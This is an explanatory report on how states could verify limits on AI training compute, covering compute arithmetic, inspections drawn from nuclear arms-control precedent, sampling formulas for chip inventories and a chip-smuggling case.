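# Verifying AI training compute with partial access: inspections, continuity of knowledge and what stays outside audit

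## What does it mean to verify training compute?

Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to make an AI model. Verifying it means checking what a developer or a state claims about that total, including the claim that it leaves nothing out. Governments would need such checks if they agreed to limit, declare or pause the largest training runs. Each would want evidence that the others were keeping their word, but would also have reasons to keep foreign inspectors away from its best models and its military computing. The practical problem is therefore how much an outsider can establish with partial access, seeing only some of the machines and almost none of the software.

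Research on verifying AI training compute is recent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper written largely at the research organisation RAND, count only a handful of papers on the subject between 2023 and 2025, whereas nuclear arms control methods have been refined over decades. They also warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies in the paper.

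Diplomacy between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, has so far produced talks and plans for a warning channel. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, in closely matching texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). President Trump then met Xi Jinping and announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or when negotiations would begin. As reported, none of these announcements mentions inspections,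 declarations of chips or a cap on training. In the United States, Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation", while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the talks to yield at most a way of notifying incidents. VOA also reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

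### The parties and the machines

Writers on verification use two terms from computer security. The *prover* is the state or company whose compute use is being checked, and the *verifier* is the party that checks it. A state can act as prover for all the companies on its territory. The verifier can be a rival state, as when the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles, or a third party such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes. Baker and colleagues assume that the prover first declares its large computing sites and what it does with them, and that the verifier then checks at intervals that the declarations are correct and complete. Deciding what happens to a prover caught cheating is a matter of enforcement, which is separate from verification, although refusing to cooperate could itself count as a violation.

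The machines are AI chips, processors specialised for AI work that run by the thousand in data centres. Sites hold chips of many makes and ages, so a common way to measure their combined computing power is in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power.

These chips do two main kinds of work, training and inference. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Fine-tuning, a later round of adjustment to an existing model, also changes the weights and so counts as training. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. The same chips can do both and can switch between them without being recabled, which causes much of the difficulty in verifying training compute.

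### The arithmetic of a limit

The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. For a given run:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second. Utilisation is the share of that speed that goes into useful work. It falls well short of 100% because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

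Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents at five sites and has accepted a limit of 10^26 FLOP for any single training run. An H100 peaks at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format usually used for training. At 40% utilisation, each chip delivers about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second, so all of them together deliver 4×10^19 per second, or about 3.5×10^24 a day. A single run using all the chips would reach the limit in about 29 days.

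The same run takes 39 days at 30% utilisation and 23 days at 50%. If the five sites are equal in size, one of them working alone needs about 145 days. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led from the University of Oxford, advises against relying on the distance between sites to slow training. It assumes, as a deliberately pessimistic starting point, that developers will be able to spread one run over distant data centres with little loss of efficiency.

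The declared chips, all of them legal, could perform more than twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year, so one such run takes up about 8% of their annual capacity. A verifier who had satisfactorily accounted for 90% of the year's computing would still have left room for slightly more than one run at the limit. The verifier can therefore conclude very little about compliance from an accurate count of the chips, and also needs to know how the prover divided up the chips' time.

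### Four claims

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into four subgoals, based on where a violation could occur. Any large use of compute is either declared or undeclared. A declaration may be false, or it may be true and describe something the rules forbid. An undeclared use must take place either on a cluster (a group of connected chips) that the verifier knows about or on one that it does not. The verifier therefore needs to establish that declared uses are accurate, that declared uses meet the rules, that declared clusters have no undeclared uses, and that there are no undeclared clusters. Together, these four conditions imply compliance, though in practice the verifier will be less than fully certain of each and might settle for, say, 90% confidence.

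For a plain cap on training compute, checking an accurate declaration against the rule is easy. Once the verifier knows that a run used 6×10^25 FLOP, comparing this with 10^26 takes no further evidence. (Other rules, such as a ban on certain training data or a required safety test, would keep this step difficult.) The location of the chips, on the other hand, deserves a place of its own. Baker and colleagues treat it as one means of ruling out hidden clusters, but under a cap every calculation starts from the number of chips at each site. In the example, then, the verifier has these claims to check:

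1. The declared chips are where they should be. All 100,000 H100-equivalents are at the five sites, and nobody has carried some of them off.
2. Their declared uses are accurate. A run reported at 6×10^25 FLOP was really that size, and chips reported as serving customers were serving customers.
3. They had no undeclared uses. Chips that the state reported as idle were not training a model.
4. No undeclared clusters exist. There is no sixth site. One with only 10,000 H100-equivalents would reach the limit in about 290 days.

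The list runs roughly from easier to harder. Harack and colleagues explain that a prover can show that something exists by producing it, but showing that something does not exist takes a great deal of indirect evidence and may still leave the verifier in doubt. The claims that there were no undeclared uses and that there are no undeclared clusters are both negative, but the first is easier to verify because known chips have a finite capacity. If the verifier trusts the chip count, and verified jobs fill nearly all of the 3.5×10^24 FLOP available each day, little is left for a secret run on those chips. The verifier cannot put a similar upper bound on compute at a hidden site without also knowing how many chips the world has produced and where they went. Harack and colleagues admit that secret chip production could make even that calculation wrong, although the verifier could at least roughly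 estimate how many chips are missing from the count, because money and engineers committed to known factories are not available for a secret one.

Strong verification of one claim does not make up for weak verification of another. A prover who intends to cheat will look for the method least likely to be discovered, so Baker and colleagues estimate a regime's overall chance of detecting a violation as roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would detect a false record 90% of the time but a secret site only 20% of the time, a cheating prover would build the secret site, and the regime's overall chance of detection would be about 20%. This is a rule of thumb, because secret sites are expensive and some provers might falsify records instead, despite the higher risk of discovery.

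Cheats could also split a forbidden training run, doing half of it unreported at declared sites and half at a hidden one, so that each half is small enough to pass. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a buffer against this, for example by halving the threshold for each part of the check.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes gathering evidence at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This evidence would help check the accuracy of declared uses and detect undeclared uses of known clusters. The paper leaves undeclared compute entirely out of scope, which is reasonable for engineering research. But a verification regime is only as strong as its weakest part, so even a perfect version of the method would leave the regime no better than its ability to find undeclared clusters.

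### Why chips are the thing to check

Training an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute, and a verifier could in principle track any of them. But data and algorithms fit on a storage device, and Harack and colleagues judge it extremely difficult for a prover to show credibly that nobody has copied a dataset. Electricity is easier to measure, but far too many other things use it. Chips have less of both problems because they are physical objects that do one job much better than general-purpose hardware does, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them.

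The chips also come through a narrow supply chain. The Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that cutting-edge chips require, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture. Harack and colleagues contrast this with cyber weapons, which a person might write anywhere in the world on a few hundred dollars' worth of ordinary hardware. They think verification may be nearly impossible for such weapons. The chip supply chain may not stay narrow, however. Bessent said in November 2026 that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought the Chinese effort was many years behind, but chips that a country makes for itself do not appear in anyone else's sales records.

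A more basic objection is that the number of operations used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. Algorithms improve each year, so the same 10^26 FLOP yields a more capable model and a fixed compute limit constrains capability less. Baker and colleagues accept this. They think holding back any particular capability indefinitely is probably unviable, and see verification as a way to oversee the frontier while others prepare defences. A compute-based scheme also misses small operations. Their analysis covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, and they concede that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on far fewer. Harack and colleagues add that inference now plays a potentially much larger role in what AI systems achieve, and a cap on training does not limit inference. These are good reasons not to expect too much of a compute limit, but weaker reasons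 to check something else instead, because data and algorithms would be even harder to account for.

### What a visitor to a data centre can see

Chips may be easy to count, but it is very hard to tell what they are doing by looking at them. Suppose an inspector walks into one of the five sites in the middle of a forbidden training run. She can see the layout of the building, make an inventory of the machines and follow the connections between them. Harack and colleagues think human senses would pick up little else. The racks would look the same if the chips were being used to answer customers' questions, because general-purpose hardware can do both, and training differs from inference in the sequence of operations inside the chips and the changing contents of their memory.

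Verifying AI training is often harder than inspecting arms because an AI chip is a permitted object with some forbidden uses. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, and having any such missile after the deadline for destroying them was a violation. Satellite pictures show the rough scale of a data centre but not its purpose. Harack and colleagues allow one exception, for the case where training across several sites turns out not to work. An enormous and expensive single site would then suggest that its owner was building an enormous model. They also note that even with substantial data on hardware usage, it is very hard to classify workloads reliably, including when nobody is trying to hide anything.

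Because the inspector can learn so little, a state can more easily let her in. A visitor to a missile base may notice weaknesses unrelated to the treaty, but a visitor to a data centre is very unlikely to learn anything sensitive unless the state has put military equipment in the same building. Inspections also need no new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible controls, rates them as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

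That drawback matters a good deal when a forbidden training run takes 29 days. Inspectors who came every three months could find all 100,000 chips in place on two consecutive visits and miss the entire run. They also could not be sure that the chips had stayed there between visits. Inspection regimes therefore depend on what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken basis for believing that what a verifier once checked is still true. If inspectors counted 20,000 chips at a site in March, seals, cameras or other safeguards must give them grounds in June to believe that nobody has since added, removed or exchanged any.

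## What can an inspector establish with each degree of access?

A state that refuses to let foreigners into its data centres may still accept guards at the gate, and it can do little about satellites overhead. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten methods for detecting forbidden training runs and data centres, grouped by whose permission the verifier needs. Five are unilateral, so a government can use them without the suspected state's permission: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three depend on access for inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two depend on hardware, with chips that report their own location or send an alert when someone uses them for a forbidden purpose. Chip-making countries would first have to agree to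 build such chips.

Wasil and colleagues compiled the list from the literature on AI and arms control and from informal interviews, and they do not claim that it is complete. They name ways to evade each method but leave testing to later work, so they give no detection rates.

What a verifier learns depends more on how close it gets to the machines than on what permission it needs, though permission is the natural way for a government deciding what to sign to sort the methods. Closer access adds a good deal to what the verifier knows about declared sites, but much less to what it knows about undeclared ones.

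### From outside

Arms controllers use the term *national technical means* for the satellites, radar and other systems with which one state watches another without its permission. (Wasil and colleagues also include informants and financial records.) The first US-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles relied on national technical means alone for verification, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Data centres also suit observation from above, because they give off heat that is hard to mask and commercial satellites can pick out their cooling equipment. A jump in chip imports that the declared sites could not explain could also point to undeclared sites.

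These methods mainly test the claim that no undeclared clusters exist, and a determined prover can evade each of them. Wasil and colleagues mention putting the machines underground, pumping the heat into a large body of water, building the data centre inside a power plant and making the chips domestically. At a known site, the verifier can roughly estimate the number of operations from measured power use. But Wasil and colleagues expect coarse readings to catch only large violations, and a monthly total does not separate training from inference.

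The prover can also submit its own reports without granting much access. Baker argues that these reports are worth having even when they are false, because a detailed lie is easier to expose than a vague one. For example, a single visit could hardly disprove a state's claim to have 100,000 chips in total, but if the state declares 20,000 at each of five addresses, a count at any one of them could show that the declaration is wrong.

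False reports can also contradict other documents. Syria bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, and told the IAEA it was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals. But the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria's atomic energy agency had stopped the deliveries after a building at the suspected reactor site was destroyed. The IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely tried to build a secret reactor.

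### At the gates

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could check what left the other's factory without entering the production halls. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, uses the case to show how far two rivals once went in allowing inspections.

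Guards at a data centre would provide evidence that the declared chips are still there, and would make it harder to divert them to a hidden cluster. But they would have a harder job than the monitors at Votkinsk, who only had to examine objects large enough to hold a banned missile, because an AI chip fits in a suitcase. The guards would also learn nothing about how anyone was using the chips, because the results leave by cable.

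### Visits to declared sites

New START, the treaty that capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each, is the fullest recent model for regular visits. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" inspections, at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers, and eight were "Type Two" inspections, at sites that held only weapons not ready for launch.

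In a Type One inspection, the inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, the casings that each carry a single warhead back through the atmosphere. The host state could cover the casings to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The two states had already exchanged lists of the number of warheads on each missile, so the inspectors could compare their count with the entry for that missile. If a state had overloaded one missile in ten, ten random picks would have had about a 65% chance of including at least one overloaded missile.

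The treaty's defenders also argued that its inspections covered the sites thoroughly. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compares New START's 18 inspections a year for 35 Russian sites (0.51 per site) with the 28 a year for 70 sites (0.40 per site) under its predecessor, START I. The Center nevertheless endorses describing the new rate as almost twice the old one, reasoning that one Type One inspection could verify what had previously taken two.

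New START's last years suggest what the inspections had contributed. Both sides stopped inspecting during the Covid-19 pandemic, Russia refused to resume in 2022, and President Putin suspended the treaty in February 2023. NTI's *The End of New START* recounts that Russia also stopped sending the required data and notifications. The United States detected no large breach of the limits, but the State Department reported three years in a row that it could not confirm Russian compliance with the warhead limit, mainly because it had no inspectors at the bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia may have slightly exceeded that limit during parts of 2024. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never answered a Russian offer to keep observing the limits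 informally. Trump, Xi and Putin promised dialogue on nuclear risks when they met on 19 November but announced no successor treaty, according to Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control On Agenda*.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that a data centre inspector check the chips' serial numbers against the declared inventory, confirm that the site's total computing power is within the agreed limit and look for signs of tampering. These checks support the claim that the declared chips are in place. At a chip factory, an inspector could use the floor area and the number of lithography machines to put an upper bound on output. This helps support the claim that no undeclared clusters exist, provided there is no secret factory.

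But counting chips, unlike counting warheads, is not enough to establish compliance. If the verifier makes 18 visits a year, on random dates, across the five sites in the earlier example, the chance that at least one visit falls within a 29-day forbidden run using all the chips is about 77%. Even then, the inspector could not recognise the run by sight. Wasil and colleagues therefore think visits are likely to detect unauthorised training only if the chips keep some form of activity log, and they list doctored logs among the ways to evade an inspection.

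### Challenge inspections

In a *challenge inspection*, a verifier goes at short notice to a place where it suspects a violation, whether or not the state has declared the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for these inspections. The IAEA has similar powers in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol, a stronger form of its safeguards agreement that lets inspectors go almost anywhere. Baker explains that remote observation needs to be backed by such inspections because satellite pictures may be ambiguous and documents from a rival's intelligence agency may be forged.

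The IAEA's older system focused on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the rules. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest version of each type of nuclear verification. This record is encouraging, but it cannot include undiscovered violations.

For AI, a challenge inspection is most useful against an undeclared cluster. If inspectors find 10,000 undeclared AI chips in a warehouse, they have found a violation without having to work out what the chips were computing. Speed matters more than in nuclear inspections, where wiping a surface with a cloth can pick up particles of material that has already been removed. Chips leave no such residue, so if the prover had time to remove them, the inspectors might find only an empty hall with an unusually large power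 supply. At a declared site, a surprise visit has the same weakness as a planned one.

Someone also has to request the inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenges have historically gone unused when a great power backed the suspected violator. They propose that unusual patterns in monitoring data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. In an agreement between the United States and China, the suspect would itself be a great power, which makes the proposal more attractive but also harder to negotiate. Innocent activity would sometimes trigger an inspection, so each side would have to decide how many false alarms and visits by foreign inspectors it could accept.

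The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar decision over nuclear tests. Seismograph readings could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete test ban seemed to require visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had lowered its number to seven, and the Soviet Union was again talking of two or three.

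That April, the press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* described a Western compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Khrushchev rejected all inspections on 15 July. The Office of the Historian's *338. Editorial Note* records that the American and British negotiators then said they would accept, without inspections, a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground testing, which had caused the dispute over inspections, remained legal.

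Daley (2026) says in *Proving the Negative* that neither quota, three inspections a year or seven, came from a technical expert, and that each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Simple arithmetic supports him. If seismographs had recorded 100 ambiguous tremors a year, seven random inspections would have reached 7% of them and three would have reached 3%. Careful selection would have improved both figures, but neither quota could have given near-certainty. The inspections were valuable as a deterrent, and seismologists could not determine how much deterrence was enough. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* also notes disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections were necessary.

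A compute cap at least sets a threshold for the same judgment. In the example, one run at the limit would take 8% of the year's computing, so the unexplained share has to stay below 8%. Getting that share well below 8% takes more access, and Daley mainly worries that access will reveal more than whether the prover complied. As AI tools for analysing data improve, the same records will help the verifier detect more violations but also infer more of the prover's secrets. An arrangement that both governments accept one year could therefore seem too revealing a few years later.

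### Staying on site

The verifier can close the gaps between visits by keeping people or instruments at the site. Wasil and colleagues describe continuous monitoring, in which inspectors are present at all times, and note that START I provided for it at certain facilities. The IAEA mostly uses equipment for this, such as cameras and seals.

During a two-day research event in April 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues used a database covering 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 to compare how common different types of inspection have been. They distinguished inspections that the parties carry out on each other, inspections by a body that the treaty creates, and inspections that the parties delegate to an existing organisation. In bilateral treaties, the parties did the inspecting 95% of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors in 47.4%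 of cases, compared with 4.9% for bilateral treaties. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring 8 to 9 times as often as parties inspecting each other. The researchers conclude from this that an AI treaty should rely first on continuous monitoring of compute, with visits as a backstop.

The figures are a weaker guide than this suggests. They describe what negotiators wrote into treaties, which is little evidence of what the monitoring caught. Part of the difference is also probably due to subject matter, since international bodies watch stored nuclear material and listen for explosions, and fixed instruments suit both tasks better than they suit counting missiles on submarines. The study is also aimed at a multilateral AI treaty. For an agreement between only the United States and China, the same data would favour mutual inspection. They would also offer a precedent for protecting satellite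 observation, since all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment appear in bilateral treaties.

At a data centre, permanent staff could confirm that the chips stayed in place and might notice someone tampering with the hardware. To learn how the chips were being used, they would need instruments closer to the computation. The two hardware-dependent methods of Wasil and colleagues put these instruments inside the chips. A chip could send an alert if the prover connected it to more than a permitted number of other chips or ran certain forbidden operations. Nvidia has sold graphics cards that use checks in the firmware and drivers (the low-level software that runs a device) to detect when their owner is mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

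Such alerts would support the claim that declared chips had no undeclared uses. Location tracking could also help detect hidden clusters, since it might reveal where a diverted chip had been moved. Both work only if the prover cannot alter the chip or fake its location, and a prover might also spread out a training run so that no group of chips triggers the alert. The many advanced chips already in circulation lack these mechanisms, so the verifier would have to find a way to add them or wait until the owners retired the chips.

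### Records, staff and code

The most intrusive access is to the developer itself. Inspectors would read the records of training runs, review code and interview staff. This is the most direct way to check that declared uses are accurate, because inspectors can get the size of a run from its log and ask the people who ran it whether the log is complete. Interviews are also the only part of a developer inspection likely to reveal much about undeclared clusters, because someone has to build and operate them.

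A state might stop its employees from contacting a foreign inspectorate, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews, which would give every employee a chance to speak. They also suggest paying for information. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports, and three people who exposed the misuse of customer funds at Merrill Lynch shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement. It is much less certain that money would work as well in a country that treats such disclosures as espionage.

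Developers can hide code, and a state can move the work to an organisation it has never registered as an AI developer. Inspectors would then find nothing wrong in the registered company's records.

The comparison with older inspectorates also looks weakest for code review. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that inspectors at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They add that inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work for chemical weapons, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. They also object that sarin has no civilian use but the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. A plain compute cap avoids much of this last problem because inspectors need to establish only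 the size of a run, not its purpose. The pay gap matters little for checking serial numbers, but it would seriously hinder recruiting people who can tell whether a developer's code matches its records.

| Degree of access | What the verifier sees | Claims it supports | What stays unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: national technical means and the prover's reports | Buildings, heat, power use, trade; declared numbers and addresses | No undeclared clusters (partly) | What the chips are doing; small or well-hidden sites |
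| Perimeter and gates | People and goods going in and out | Declared chips are in place | All computing inside; sites with no guards |
| Visits to declared sites | Chips, serial numbers, layout, signs of tampering | Declared chips are in place; uses only with trustworthy logs | Past and present workloads; changes between visits |
| Challenge inspections | A suspected site at short notice | No undeclared clusters, if the verifier knows where to look | Sites that nobody suspects; workloads at declared sites |
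| Permanent staff or instruments | Continuous presence of the chips; alerts if the chips can send them | Declared chips are in place; no undeclared uses (with suitable chips) | Most of what a run contains; older chips without the mechanisms; most hidden clusters |
| Records, interviews and code | Logs, software and staff accounts | Declared uses are accurate; no undeclared uses; sometimes a lead to a hidden cluster | Falsified or withheld records; unregistered developers |

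## How is the first inventory of AI chips checked?

Inspectors at a declared site compare what they find with what the prover has reported. The first comparison produces the *baseline inventory*, a checked list of which chips exist and where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to make one. States report the data centres that hold AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry of them. Inspectors then look for a random sample of those chips.

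### From the declaration to the racks

The prover first declares its sites and the type and serial number of every AI chip at each one. If all the chips in the running example are H100s, the list has 100,000 entries, 20,000 for each of the five sites. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists what inspectors of exported American chips should have before they travel: the serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff who will show them round. Arms control inspectors would need much the same information.

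Inspectors then compare the declaration with other parties' records. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would use several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and from server builders such as Dell. International inspectors could examine samples of them. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest tracing a random sample of chips through invoices, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. They rate the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures.

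Outside records can reveal chips that the prover left off its own list. If inspectors draw serial numbers only from that list, they may find that a listed chip is missing, but they will never ask about an unlisted one. Suppose manufacturers delivered 110,000 chips to a state that declares 100,000. The totals show the gap, but the state could say that the other 10,000 had broken or that their owners had sold them abroad. With the manufacturers' serial numbers, inspectors can pick some of those 10,000 and ask to see the scrap or the buyer's receipt. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price and certify their destruction, so that nobody repairs them for secret use.

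Current US export records would support only part of the check on a first inventory. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, has the quantities and end users that exporters report. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these figures are running totals of shipments, not counts of what is at a site now. The bureau's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, although operators in a special programme for approved data centres must keep them and report twice a year.

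At the site, inspectors look for unlisted chips by counting the chips in the racks and searching rooms that supposedly hold none. Baker would also post inspectors at the exits, so that staff could not move chips out of a room before the search reached it. To check that the listed chips are actually there, inspectors choose serial numbers from the list and ask to see those chips.

### How many chips to check

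Inspectors do not need to examine all 100,000 chips. Let *f* be the share of entries on the list that are false. An inspector who picks one entry at random has a chance of 1 − *f* of picking a true one. If she makes *n* independent picks, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance *P* of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Rearranging gives the number of checks needed for a chosen level of *P*:

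n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − f)

If 1,000 of the 100,000 listed chips are missing, *f* is 1%. One hundred checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one missing chip, 200 have an 87% chance, and 299 are enough for 95%.

| Chips missing from a list of 100,000 | False share, *f* | Checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 29 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 100 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
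| 10 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |

For small shares, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *f*, so a discrepancy one tenth the size takes ten times as many checks. Baker notes that the formula slightly overestimates the checks needed because it allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice. This overestimate matters only for very large samples. With ten chips missing, inspectors would need about 26,000 checks if they never repeated a chip.

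The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list if the share of false entries stays the same. Finding a 1% discrepancy in a list of a million chips also takes 299 checks. But a given number of missing chips makes up a smaller share of a longer list, so detecting them takes more checks. Baker considers an extreme case in which the world has 2.5 billion chips and a violator needs 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. A 90% chance of detection would take 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year. He estimates that IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year when they take inventories at nuclear facilities.

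The agreement's compute limit determines how small a discrepancy the verifier needs to find. Under the example's limit of 10^26 FLOP, 1,000 diverted chips would take nearly eight years to complete a forbidden run. Completing one within a year would take about 7,900 chips, and 37 checks would have a 95% chance of exposing a gap that large. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 10^24 FLOP and calculate that 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach it in under 12 days, though they assume faster chips than the example does. With a limit that low, the verifier would have good reason to worry if 1% of the chips were missing.

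If 300 checks find nothing wrong, some chips may still be missing. A list with at least 1% false entries would pass all 300 checks less than 5% of the time, but a list with 200 missing chips would pass more often than not.

The formula also fails if the sample is not random. Staff who can steer inspectors towards particular racks can make sure those racks are in order. Checking chips at only one randomly chosen site is not good enough either. If the prover took all 1,000 missing chips from one of its five sites, inspectors would have at most a 20% chance of finding the gap, however many chips they examined. They need to sample from the whole list and visit every site where a sampled chip is listed.

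The prover must fix the list before the draw. Otherwise it could see which serial numbers came up and then correct any false entries among them, perhaps by reporting that a missing chip had left for another site the day before. Baker suggests making sites hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, which would rule out that excuse for recent arrivals. A prover that did not want to reveal the whole list early could hand over a *commitment*, a short cryptographic fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone changed an entry. Inspectors would also have to reach the selected chips before anyone could bring them in from elsewhere.

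Even an honest list will contain some errors. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, the five sites would replace about 450 chips annually. If the list were a year out of date, 300 checks would have a 74% chance of finding at least one innocent mismatch, compared with about 11% if it were a month out of date. Inspectors who find a single mismatch should therefore ask for the repair log before accusing anyone.

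### Real serial numbers on fake machines

The calculation so far assumes that an inspector will recognise a false entry, but a recent American smuggling case suggests that she may not. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Super Micro sent restricted servers to China and put thousands of replicas in their place in the warehouse. Surveillance cameras allegedly filmed two of the conspirators using a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and reapply them to the replicas. Prosecutors say the same replicas later passed a US Commerce Department audit. One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has pleaded guilty to four counts (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for 2 November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's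 *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

If the allegations are true, a larger sample would probably not have helped, because with thousands of fakes in the warehouse, even a few random checks would very likely have included one. Let *d* be the chance that an inspector who examines a false entry notices the problem. The formula then becomes 1 − (1 − *df*)^*n*, so if *d* is zero, no sample is large enough. With 1% of entries false, inspectors who notice half the fakes need about 600 checks for a 95% chance of detection, and those who notice one in ten need about 3,000. These figures are optimistic, because a replica good enough to fool an inspector once will probably fool her again.

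Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to test whether the equipment works, look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and check the identity of the people they meet. One of the defendants allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. They also suggest using the serial number as a first screen and confirming it with *attestation*, in which a powered-on chip proves its identity using a secret key stored inside it. This would expose an empty case with a genuine sticker. But Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure enough to stop the most capable states from extracting the key, which would let another device impersonate the chip.

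The verifier can also ask the prover to bring chips out of the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the United States select exported chips at random and request that they be shipped to a nearby embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to retrieve a chip from another country first. Under a treaty, inspectors could instead examine the chips closely in a neutral building, without entering the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald expect such requests to add only a small fraction to the normal replacement of faulty chips. In the example, however, 300 requests would add to about 450 ordinary replacements a year, so doing the entire baseline check this way would be a noticeable burden.

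### Accounting for new and old chips

The inventory starts to go out of date with the next delivery, and Baker's chip-accounting scheme is designed to keep it current. He presents the scheme as a demonstration that methods with nuclear precedents could work, and says it is not a policy recommendation.

Under the scheme, every cutting-edge AI chip has a unique identifier. States tell an international organisation where each chip is and what its technical specifications are, and they update the reports regularly. They also report the machines that make the chips. Chips of data-centre quality may be only in factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination sites (where workers destroy old chips), or in transit between them for a limited time. At each site, inspectors can work out how many chips to expect:

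chips expected now = chips at the last count + arrivals − departures − chips destroyed

A state could hide chips from this account by falsely reporting that it had melted them down. Baker suggests having inspectors or cameras monitor the destruction, or requiring the state to store old chips until they are obsolete.

The scheme is based on the observation that a chip at an undeclared site must either have been made secretly or have left a declared site. If the verifier can watch for both, it depends less on searching the whole country. To detect secret production, Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines, tracking purchases of materials and monitoring factory gates.

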